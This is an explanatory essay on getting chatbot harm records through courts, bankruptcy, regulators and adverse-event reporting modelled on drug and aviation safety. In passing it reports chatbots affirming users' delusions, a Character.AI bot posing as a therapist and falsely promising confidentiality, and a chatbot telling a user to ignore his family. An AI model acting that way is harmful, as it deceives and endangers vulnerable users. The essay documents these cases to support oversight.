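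A recent ruling may help families get chat records. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, restricts when companies may disclose users' messages. In a case about a mass shooting, a federal judge found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If other courts agree, companies will find it harder to treat chat histories like private email. But the judge was deciding whether to seal records already in a lawsuit, so a family that hasn't sued can't rely on her decision.

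In 2018, Germany's highest civil court ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl killed by an underground train had inherited her contract with Facebook and could use her account. They wanted to read her messages to find out whether she had meant to die. The ruling helps grieving parents but reduces the child's privacy.

Until the law is clearer, relatives should act quickly, because OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, which could be before any court date. They should keep the person's phone and computer charged and avoid resetting them, leave the account and its subscription open, and send the company a dated letter asking it to preserve the conversations and related safety records.

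### Preserving and producing 20 million conversations

Courts use several kinds of order to control records:

- A *preservation order* forbids a party to delete them.
- A *production order* makes the party hand them to the other side.
- A *protective order* limits who may read them and for what purpose.
- A *sealing order* keeps them out of the public court file.

The best-documented dispute over chatbot logs involved all of these tools, though it was about copyright. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers' lawsuits later joined it in a federal court in Manhattan. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Answering that requires a count and a denominator from company-held logs, as does finding out how often ChatGPT affirms delusions.

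In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order affected a huge number of people outside the case, though not ChatGPT Enterprise customers. One user tried to intervene, calling it mass surveillance. Wang refused because the order only required OpenAI to store the chats and did not make them public. The duty to save new chats ended in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved for the case.

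The parties then disputed which conversations OpenAI had to produce. The publishers wanted 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and give the publishers only the conversations that seemed to involve their work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in de-identified form. She refused to reconsider in December 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

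OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. It also argued that a whole conversation reveals much more than a single question and answer, and that users had never agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read theirs. The publishers replied that they needed to see what people used ChatGPT for when it wasn't copying articles, to judge whether it was competing with newspapers. They also didn't want OpenAI to decide which conversations were relevant.

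Wang accepted that users had a real privacy interest but thought three protections were enough: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order would restrict who could read the rest. Stein added that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps. Stein's argument is a weak answer to the privacy objection, because someone who tells a chatbot about an affair has chosen to share it with OpenAI's computers, not with the lawyers in a copyright case.

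The publishers' argument about ordinary conversations is much stronger, and it would apply equally to a lawsuit about harm. If a company could choose which chats to produce, a court would see only what the company had selected and could not reliably tell how common the problem was among all chats.

A sample of this size affects people unequally. Suppose OpenAI held 20 billion conversations. The chance that any one of them was in the sample would be 20 million / 20 billion, or one in 1,000. For a user with *n* conversations:

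chance that at least one is in the sample = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Someone with ten conversations would have a 1% chance of having at least one in the sample, and someone with 1,000 would have a 63% chance. People who confide in a chatbot every night are the most likely to have a conversation exposed. Yet the sample would usually contain only one or two of their conversations, so it could rarely show how a delusion developed over seven weeks.

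Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing, for two years, that it had tools to search for their content. They asked the court to punish the company. These accusations come from an opponent in a lawsuit, but they show that a preservation order is only useful if someone can check whether the company obeyed it.

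Courts also see chats one person at a time. The *Washington Post* found chats used in 12 legal cases in August 2026. There are probably others, since much evidence never appears in a public file. A user who sues over a chatbot can expect the defendant to ask for the whole account, and perhaps for conversations with other chatbots.

### Who gets to keep a transcript secret?

The ruling on the Stored Communications Act came from lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, six of them children, and then herself. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 but hadn't told the police, and she had opened another.

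OpenAI asked the court to keep all her chat logs sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Corley refused, finding that the company hadn't given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because journalists had already made many of the conversations public. She ordered the company to release the logs on 8 December, except for passages with advice on making explosives and other weapons, which will remain secret while the parties draft a narrow sealing proposal.

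The plaintiffs also wanted to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley disagreed, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases. Without those passages, the public couldn't judge one of the most serious allegations. She could have allowed a description instead of the exact words, which would have protected more of the teenager's privacy but left readers to trust whoever wrote the description.

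OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. The police hadn't asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and Corley noted that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest while the request was pending for a month or more. The lack of claims was a sound reason to doubt the company's argument, but it is weaker evidence about friends or classmates whom Van Rootselaar may have mentioned, since they might not know they appear in the logs. The court could have appointed someone to read the conversations on their behalf before release.

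### The Character.AI bankruptcy

A company may also pass its users' conversations to a new owner. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and some reports have since described it as selling its users' chats. As of 5 December, it had chosen a buyer at auction, but the court hadn't approved the sale.

The proposed buyer is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the firm was set up on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and that a judge later made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. The opening offer was $10 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid as more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration".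 The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives $24.7 million in cash alone, so the two figures may describe the same bid.

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the service running, and users' information will move with it so they can still open their accounts and chat histories. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. Character.AI also says that Disney, which is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, will get no user data.

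Forty-two attorneys general have objected to the transfer. They count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The company says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. But *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) notes the states' claim that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. The data of a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would probably be transferred.

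The buyer's contract in the Character.AI sale depends on a court order that would transfer the chats without further consent from users, and the seller's privacy promises end when the sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). An earlier draft of the contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and Washington, D.C., had set for user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Character.AI maintains that its privacy policy already allows the transfer, but users may have thought otherwise. In a test cited by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, promised that everything would stay between it and the user.

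American bankruptcy law provides for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the judge on some sales of personal data. The ombudsman can recommend conditions, but the judge decides whether to impose them. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. He ordered the appointment on 17 November, two weeks before the auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) says the role covers chat data, AI-related assets and the running of the platform, so the review could extend to models trained on the chats.

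Deleting the archive would also cause problems, because a user who later realises that a chatbot harmed them may have no other copy. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, so some claimants will need the records for longer than they expected. The judge could require the seller to let every user download or delete their history before the transfer. The judge could also order an independent custodian to keep an encrypted copy of records connected to known claims, and bar the buyer from using that copy for training or advertising.

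Character.AI settled several lawsuits over suicide and self-harm in January 2026. A settlement can pay a family years earlier than a trial would, but the public usually never sees the evidence that both sides collected.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can act before anyone has proved an injury, and their powers differ widely:

| Power | Who can use it | What they can get | What becomes public |
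|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study order | US Federal Trade Commission | Written answers about how companies run and test chatbots | A combined report, if the FTC publishes one |
| FTC subpoena | The same agency, in an investigation | Documents and testimony | Usually little unless it sues or settles |
| State consumer lawsuit | A state attorney general | Records relevant to the claims | The complaint and any unsealed evidence |
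| SB 243 | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly counts of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | Data from the reports, without identifiers |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Internal data from very large platforms and search engines | The researchers' findings |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Reports of serious incidents | Normally nothing about a single incident |
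| UK child-death powers | Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help a coroner | Data about a child's use of an online service | Evidence heard at the inquest |

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting a company of breaking the law, but they are a slow way to inform the public. An earlier set of orders, to social media companies, led to a report in September 2024, almost four years after the FTC sent them.

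In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible violations. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, which could reveal what staff knew about harm and when. But companies' answers are normally confidential, so clinicians can't use them to advise patients.

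**State attorneys general.** Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October 2026. Florida sued in June, so, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. Because the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, the company's internal incident counts and test results should be among the most relevant records. Each judge can decide separately what to keep secret, and a document released in one state will be public everywhere.

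The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. They may have to collect some of that data to prove the claim, but they could often do so with ages, dates and account settings, without reading what the children wrote.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and people injured by a violation can sue. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe their procedures. The reports can't include any identifiers or personal information about users.

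The referral count will protect privacy better than it measures harm. If OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's chats is right, he alone would have added more than 100 referrals. A company could report more referrals because it had more suicidal users, because it had improved its detection, or because it showed a hotline number to users who weren't at risk. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have or how many harmful replies their chatbots give, and without those figures nobody can tell whether a high count is good or bad. California should ask for both, along with the number of separate accounts that received a referral.

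Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act for internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these from among services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and study a risk to society as a whole. A national regulator decides whether the request qualifies, and the company can ask for changes if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets.

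The duty to share data depends on designation by the Commission, so a chatbot isn't covered just because it has many users. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, but designating that feature might not provide access to conversations in which ChatGPT acts as a confidant. Chatbots built into platforms that are already designated are easier to bring under these rules. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed Grok.

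Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines for the initial report of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health.

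The company decides whether its model was probably involved, and often won't know that a user has died. A separate reporting duty covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as some used in medicine and hiring. General companion chatbots usually aren't in this class. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets a coroner investigating a child's death ask the regulator, Ofcom, to obtain information about what the child did online. Since September 2025, Ofcom can also order companies to preserve a dead child's data before the coroner knows which parts will matter. This protects against deletion better than the American system, where a family may first need a lawyer.

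It doesn't help the family of a 19-year-old. The act may also exclude purely private companion chatbots, since Ofcom explained in 2024 that it covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share content with one another. In February 2026, the government announced plans to bring more chatbots under the act and to make it routine to preserve records after a child's death.

### Limiting what compelled access exposes

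Courts and regulators can compel a company to hand over unflattering records it would never volunteer, and someone who lies about those records risks punishment. But which records they obtain depends on which families can find a lawyer and which cases don't settle, so this isn't a way to count harm. The process also exposes many people who never agreed to take part. Judges and regulators can reduce that exposure by separating the claimant's records from everyone else's.

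If the bookkeeper sued, the company should produce his entire account, including edits, memory entries, model versions and safety flags. Both sides need the context, and he chose to bring the claim. Other users' conversations would be relevant only to whether the company knew about a wider problem. To establish that, his lawyers should first ask for existing test results, incident reports and counts, which contain far less private material.

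If those records don't answer the question, a random sample might. Suppose the court wants to know how often the chatbot affirmed apparent delusions in conversations that the company's system had flagged. It could appoint a neutral expert to read a random sample of 1,000 of them with names removed, using a definition both sides had agreed on beforehand. If the expert found such replies in 120 conversations, the rate would be 12%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. One person would have read 1,000 conversations, instead of two legal teams holding 20 million. Each side could challenge a small number of the expert's decisions without seeing the rest of the conversations.

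The sample should also include some conversations that the system didn't flag. The expert should choose the sample, or at least watch the company choose it.

Inspection on the company's premises, or on computers it controls, lets lawyers and experts examine records without taking copies away. The publishers suing OpenAI used this method to search its training data. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased some of the search results the publishers' experts had stored on one of the machines, and the publishers had to redo part of the work. The publishers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a change the publishers had requested. A neutral expert should therefore control the machine and keep a separate, encrypted record of every search, so that neither side can lose the evidence or secretly change it.

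## Running a standing system for reporting adverse events

When Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered, he received mostly generic replies. A drug company that received a similar message about a medicine would have had to record it, investigate it and, if the harm met the local rules for urgent cases, tell a regulator within 15 days. A standing reporting system continuously collects suspicions of harm from anyone who has them, in a form that lets staff compare thousands of reports, whereas lawsuits and investigations gather records about harm that someone already suspects.

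### How a drug report becomes a warning

The international rules for drug reports are in EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the European Union in March 2026. EMA is the European Medicines Agency. A typical report goes through six stages:

1. Staff check that the report has four minimum elements: a patient, a reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event.
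2. They keep the reporter's own words and also code the event with a standard term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators share.
3. They look for other reports of the same case and merge them.
4. They ask the reporter or the patient's doctor for missing facts, starting with harm that is both serious and absent from the product's label.
5. They search the whole database for signals.
6. Researchers test each important signal in other data, such as health records.

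The patient and reporter must be "identifiable", which means staff have reason to believe they exist. Staff don't need a name, and an age group or sex is enough for the patient. A social media username isn't enough by itself, and neither is a statement that "a few patients" fell ill. The reporter doesn't have to show, or even suggest, that the drug caused the harm. Regulators treat every spontaneously reported event as a suspected reaction, so a database of such reports contains many coincidences by design.

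Duplicate reports are common because a patient, a nurse and a doctor may all report the same event, to the drug company as well as the regulator. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) cites a study of American reports linking quinine to a blood disorder, in which 20% of 141 reports were duplicates. EMA's software first groups reports by country, sex and age, then scores how similar they are, and a person decides which are duplicates. Chatbot cases may produce even more duplicates, since the user, a sister, a psychiatrist, a lawyer and a support group could all report the same breakdown.

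In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now uses the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which launched on 11 March 2026, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. AEMS replaces or displays several older databases, including FAERS for drugs, VAERS for vaccines and MAUDE for medical devices. Together, these databases received about 6 million reports a year, according to the FDA. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA also plans to use it for consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions, but only about products it regulates. Those products normally don't include general-purpose chatbots that their makers don't sell for medical use.

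### Searching for a signal

A common way to search for signals is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed it with reports from Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report side effects. The PRR compares the share of one product's reports that mention an event with the share for all other products:

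PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting system for chatbots has received 2,200 reports:

| | Mentions delusions | Doesn't mention delusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 1,900 | 2,000 |

PRR = (40 / 200) / (100 / 2,000) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

Delusions therefore make up four times as large a share of the reports about Product X as of the reports about other chatbots. Chance could produce a high ratio from a few reports, so analysts also calculate a range:

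95% confidence interval = PRR × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)))

Here the range is about 2.9 to 5.6. A study in a catalogue kept by EMA flagged a product and event if the lower end of the range was above 1 and at least three reports had been made. Product X easily meets that rule. However, one real case and two duplicates could be enough to flag something rare.

EMA calls such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". The name is apt because the formula contains no users and no harms, only reports. Suppose that 800 users of Product X have had delusions and only eight have reported them. A newspaper then publishes a story about the product, and 32 of the others recognise themselves and write in. Nobody new has come to harm, but the PRR rises from about 1 to 4. Other changes can move it just as far:

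| What happens | Delusion reports, Product X | Delusion reports, other chatbots | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news story | 8 of 168 | 100 of 2,000 | 0.95 |
| The story brings in 32 people who had kept silent | 40 of 200 | 100 of 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Instead of 160 other complaints, Product X has only 60, because its maker fixed a billing fault | 40 of 100 | 100 of 2,000 | 8.0 |
| A second story brings in 300 delusion reports about its rivals | 40 of 200 | 400 of 2,300 | 1.15 |

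The billing example is awkward for companies because a chatbot that improves in every other respect will look worse on delusions. In the last row, news coverage of Product X's rivals could hide a real problem with Product X.

The method is still useful for deciding where to look. It produced 481 signals from British reports for 1996 to 1998. Evans and colleagues found that 70% were already known reactions, which suggests the method detects real effects. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further study. Underlying disease would be a larger problem with chatbots if people turn to them when they are already becoming ill.

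### Missing reports, publicity and misread counts

Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with the number of reactions researchers found by other means. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

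Multiplying the reports by 17 to allow for the missing 94% would not give a reliable total, because the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies. If those figures applied to chatbots, 40 reports could represent about 220 to 2,000 cases. Researchers have no comparable figures for chatbots, and the unreported share may be very different for a suicide than for a growing dependence that the user enjoys.

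Compulsory reporting helps only partly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that compliance can be low even where the law requires reports. Companies also can't report harms they never hear about, such as a hospital admission.

Publicity can cause the opposite problem by inflating the number of reports. In 2007, the maker of the thyroid medicine Eltroxin changed the inactive ingredients in New Zealand, but not the active drug. *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes how reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Tests found nothing in the new tablets that could explain the surge. Some patients may have reacted to the change, and many had real symptoms, but the number of reports mostly reflected public alarm.

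Raw counts mislead people most easily when the event is death. *Safety of mRNA vaccines administered during the initial 6 months of the US COVID-19 vaccination programme* (Rosenblum et al., 2022) counted 4,496 reports of death after about 299 million doses. Providers had to report any death after a Covid vaccination, whatever its cause, but opponents of vaccination presented counts like this as deaths that the vaccines had caused. About 1.1% of American adults die each year, so among 100 million of them, about 21,000 would die within a week of an injection that had no effect. The death reports were worth reading individually for unusual patterns, but their number alone was not evidence of danger.

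Anyone can also file a false report. In the 2000s, an American doctor, James Laidler, reported to VAERS that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and his report was entered in the database. Staff later called him and removed it with his permission. They noticed it because it was absurd, and a plausible false report would be much harder to catch.

### A success: myocarditis after Covid vaccination

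Reports can nevertheless alert regulators to a rare harm within months. In spring 2021, doctors in Israel and the American military noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men who had just received an mRNA vaccine against Covid. Oster and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, found 1,991 reports in VAERS by the end of August 2021, of which 1,626 met a medical definition of the condition. The rate was highest among boys aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer dose, at about 106 cases per million doses.

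The pattern in the reports was already suggestive. Most cases were in young men, and symptoms usually began within a few days of a dose, more often the second than the first. Publicity could have increased the number of reports, but it was less likely to produce that combination.

Researchers then checked the signal in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which holds vaccination and medical records from several large American health organisations and so doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) gives it as an example of how repeated analysis of incoming records can speed up detection. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Klein and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare people in the week after a dose with people vaccinated three to six weeks earlier. Among those aged 12 to 39, confirmed heart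 inflammation was almost ten times as common in the first week, or about 6.3 extra cases per million doses. The FDA had added a warning in June 2021, when early results from these records were already available.

The confirmation was possible because the same records held the date of each dose and each diagnosis, doctors could test for the illness, and the number of doses given was known. None of these conditions routinely holds for chatbots.

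### Sentinel: sending the question to the data

The FDA's Sentinel system lets it check signals in the records of millions of patients without collecting those records in one place. Congress told the agency to build such a system in 2007, and the full version began in 2016. A query works like this:

1. The FDA asks a precise question, such as how often new users of two drugs bleed.
2. A coordinating centre turns it into a computer program.
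3. Insurers and health organisations, which have arranged their records in the same format, run the program on their own computers.
4. They return counts, and the centre combines them.

Sentinel's early work on the blood thinner dabigatran shows why regulators need a second source, and why one check may not be enough. After the drug's approval in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) describes a query in Sentinel's pilot system in which bleeding in the gut or brain was roughly twice as common among new users of the older drug warfarin as among new users of dabigatran. Doctors already expected warfarin to cause bleeding, so they had probably reported it less often.

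That quick comparison didn't fully account for differences between the patients. In 2014, the FDA published a more careful study of more than 134,000 older Americans. It confirmed that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but found that it caused more in the gut, which the first query had missed. The many reports had exaggerated the drug's overall danger.

### Aviation: protecting the person who reports

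The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, encourages pilots to report incidents they have a strong reason to keep quiet about, such as nearly landing on the wrong runway. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots and can punish them, but NASA runs the system on the FAA's behalf, so the people who read the reports have no power over those who send them.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their contact details on a separate strip. Experienced aviation staff read it and may call with questions. They stamp the strip, return it to the reporter as a receipt and remove identifying details from the report. NASA warns the industry about urgent hazards and publishes de-identified reports. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

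If the FAA later learns of the same mistake from another source, the reporter can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension. The reporter must have sent the report within ten days, and the mistake must not have been deliberate. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or people who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

Like pilots, engineers and safety reviewers at chatbot companies may see a dangerous pattern before anyone outside does and fear for their jobs if they mention it. A similar channel could work for them, but it fits the companies themselves less well. Gailmard and colleagues suggest "safe harbor" protections from punitive enforcement for firms that report promptly and haven't been wilfully negligent. Such protections could reasonably reduce a regulator's fine, but they shouldn't prevent an injured user from suing, just as NASA's protection for pilots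 who make honest mistakes doesn't excuse airlines from compensating passengers.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A chatbot can change weekly under the same name, whereas a lithium tablet made this week is meant to be the same as one made last year. If the 40 delusion reports about Product X came from 20 versions, each version would average two reports, below the three-report threshold. But combining the versions could hide one that was unusually dangerous. The reporting system therefore needs to collect the date of each conversation, and the company needs to identify the version that was running on that date.

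Patients on the same dose of a drug receive the same substance, but each chatbot user receives different words, partly in response to their own. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports a related argument from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, that rules written for static products don't fit a system that can move from casual conversation to something like therapy in one session. A report that names only the product omits most of what the user was exposed to.

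The harm usually happens outside the product. Sentinel works because insurers' records contain both prescriptions and diagnoses, but no one routinely holds both chatbot logs and medical records. A Sentinel-style query to several companies could count how often their chatbots discouraged users from taking medication, but not how many of those users stopped taking it.

Researchers could close part of that gap by extending the planned Stanford and UCSF comparison of patients' chats and medical records to healthy volunteers. A separate organisation could match the chats to the records and let researchers see only the combined results. The researchers could test whether a person was more likely to become ill after weeks of heavy use than after weeks of lighter use. Heavy use, unlike a vaccination, can be an early symptom, so they would also need to date the first signs of illness.

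Chatbots are easier to investigate than drugs in one respect, because a transcript can show exactly what the product did and in what order, while a patient's report about a tablet rarely includes a record of how the drug acted in the body. If a user reports that a chatbot told him to stop taking lithium, a reader can check the transcript. But a central archive of such transcripts would hold the most sensitive conversations of thousands of vulnerable people, and thieves, lawyers and police would want access to it.

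### Proposals for AI

Several groups have proposed ways to adapt adverse event reporting systems. The proposals differ mainly in which harms they would cover and who would have to report them.

The frontier policy report commissioned by California's governor lists four decisions for lawmakers: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of harms, so that trivial reports don't bury the important ones, and revising the list regularly. Developers would have to report, while users could choose to. Agencies would share reports with whichever regulator already had relevant powers.

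Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American systems and support a similar plan, but their support isn't independent confirmation, because Gailmard also helped write the California report. They say a system must also specify deadlines, penalties and legal protections. They concede that reports can't show the size of a risk without figures on how many people use a model and for what.

A reporting system that starts with a narrow list of events needs to choose them carefully. A list limited to deaths and cyberattacks would miss a man who loses his job and savings to a delusion but recovers. The initial list could include death, attempted suicide, hospital admission, violence, and stopping essential medicine. Including suicide attempts and hospital admissions would capture many psychiatric crises without asking a company to diagnose anyone. Users could still report dependence or lost sleep voluntarily.

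Cost is a fair objection to a standing reporting system. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the mandatory US system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years. They expect a reporting system to cost less than most other regulation because companies pay only when something goes wrong. But the agency would still need staff to read and investigate the reports, since collecting 50,000 and investigating none would mostly give people false reassurance.

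Au Yeung and colleagues propose extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms from AI. The scheme already has a page for reporting problems with software, apps and AI. Clinicians would detect cases, researchers and developers would work out what had happened, and the regulator would check that the fix worked. That check is important because a chatbot company could announce a change that outsiders can't see, unlike the recall or new label that can follow drug reports.

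They also mention a secure record of conversations, like a flight recorder, for use after a serious incident. They recognise the loss of privacy this would involve. A flight recorder captures people at work and normally overwrites itself, whereas a chatbot recorder would preserve private confessions in case one later became evidence.

In letters to three congressional groups on 22 April 2026, the American Medical Association asked Congress to require continuing safety monitoring and adverse-event reporting for chatbots used in mental health care, with tougher standards for tools that children use. It also wants clearer rules about when such a tool counts as a medical device. If Congress applied the reporting duty only to products sold for therapy, it would miss most of the cases in the news, which involve general chatbots. Congress should therefore base the duty on how people use a chatbot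 rather than on how its maker describes it.

MedCity News' *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that the American Medical Association also thinks well-designed tools could help people who struggle to get care. A system that collects only reports of harm can't measure that benefit, so its counts alone can't justify withdrawing a chatbot.

### The phase model from public health

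Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, address a different problem: what officials should do while the numbers are still poor. During the Covid pandemic, governments used broad phases to choose their response when case counts were incomplete. The researchers define six phases for AI harms, which could apply to delusions like this:

| Phase | What it would mean for chatbot-related delusions |
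|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has documented a case, though some may exist |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases growing faster than use, without effective safeguards |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that safeguards haven't reduced |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with milder harm |
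| Rare, mitigated | Few cases, mostly mild, with working safeguards |

Analysts choose a phase after adjusting the number of incidents for late reports, the amount of use and media attention. Abraham and colleagues tested the idea on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. In the 75 incidents taken from a news-based database, the average delay before a report was 170 days, so the most recent six months will almost always look safer than they were.

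Their statistical models couldn't determine the phase reliably, so they recommend that a panel of experts decide with the models' help. This is sensible, but a panel's announcement can carry more authority than its evidence deserves. They describe how a blog post on the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud a "default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a "study".

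The case reports and transcripts rule out the first phase for delusions. The public evidence doesn't show which of the other five applies, because no company has published the same measure of harm at regular intervals. A panel could still advise clinics to ask about chatbot use, which makes sense in any of those phases.

### A draft form for chatbot harm

The form below has the four minimum elements of a drug report, but the transcript stays with the user or a trusted holder. The last column shows how the bookkeeper's sister might fill it in after he was admitted to hospital.

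| Part | What the form asks | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Age group, country, and whether they know about the report | 30 to 39; country given; not yet |
| Reporter | Relationship, what they saw themselves, and a way to contact them | Sister; saw him awake at night and read some of the chats |
| Product | Chatbot, account type, model if known, and dates of use | App named; free account; model unknown; seven weeks |
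| Event | What happened, in the reporter's own words, with the date of the first sign and the most serious result | "He thinks there's a code in the tax tables." Week two; hospital in week seven |
| Chatbot's replies | Whether it raised the belief, agreed with it, discouraged help, encouraged danger or urged the person to get help | Agreed with him and told him to ignore us; don't know who raised it |
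| Pattern of use | Hours, night use, whether the person thought it was conscious, and what happened during a break | Most nights; don't know; the hospital has only just taken him in |
| Other causes | Earlier illness, drugs, changes in medicine, bereavement, or lost sleep before use began | No earlier illness; don't know about sleep |
| Transcript | What exists, who holds it, its hash, and whether anyone has asked the company to preserve it | Nine screenshots; full chats still in his account; no |
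| Permission | Who may read the transcript, which part and for what purpose | Only he can decide |
| Other reports | Whether a clinic, company, journalist, lawyer or support group already has the case | The hospital; she also posted online |

Most of the section on use comes from Au Yeung and colleagues' questions for psychiatrists. People filing a report would have to complete only the first four parts and could answer "don't know" in the rest. Follow-up could supply missing answers. For example, with the bookkeeper's permission, his doctor could add that he had been sleeping three hours a night before he opened the account. An assessor using the WHO-UMC or Naranjo method would need to know that.

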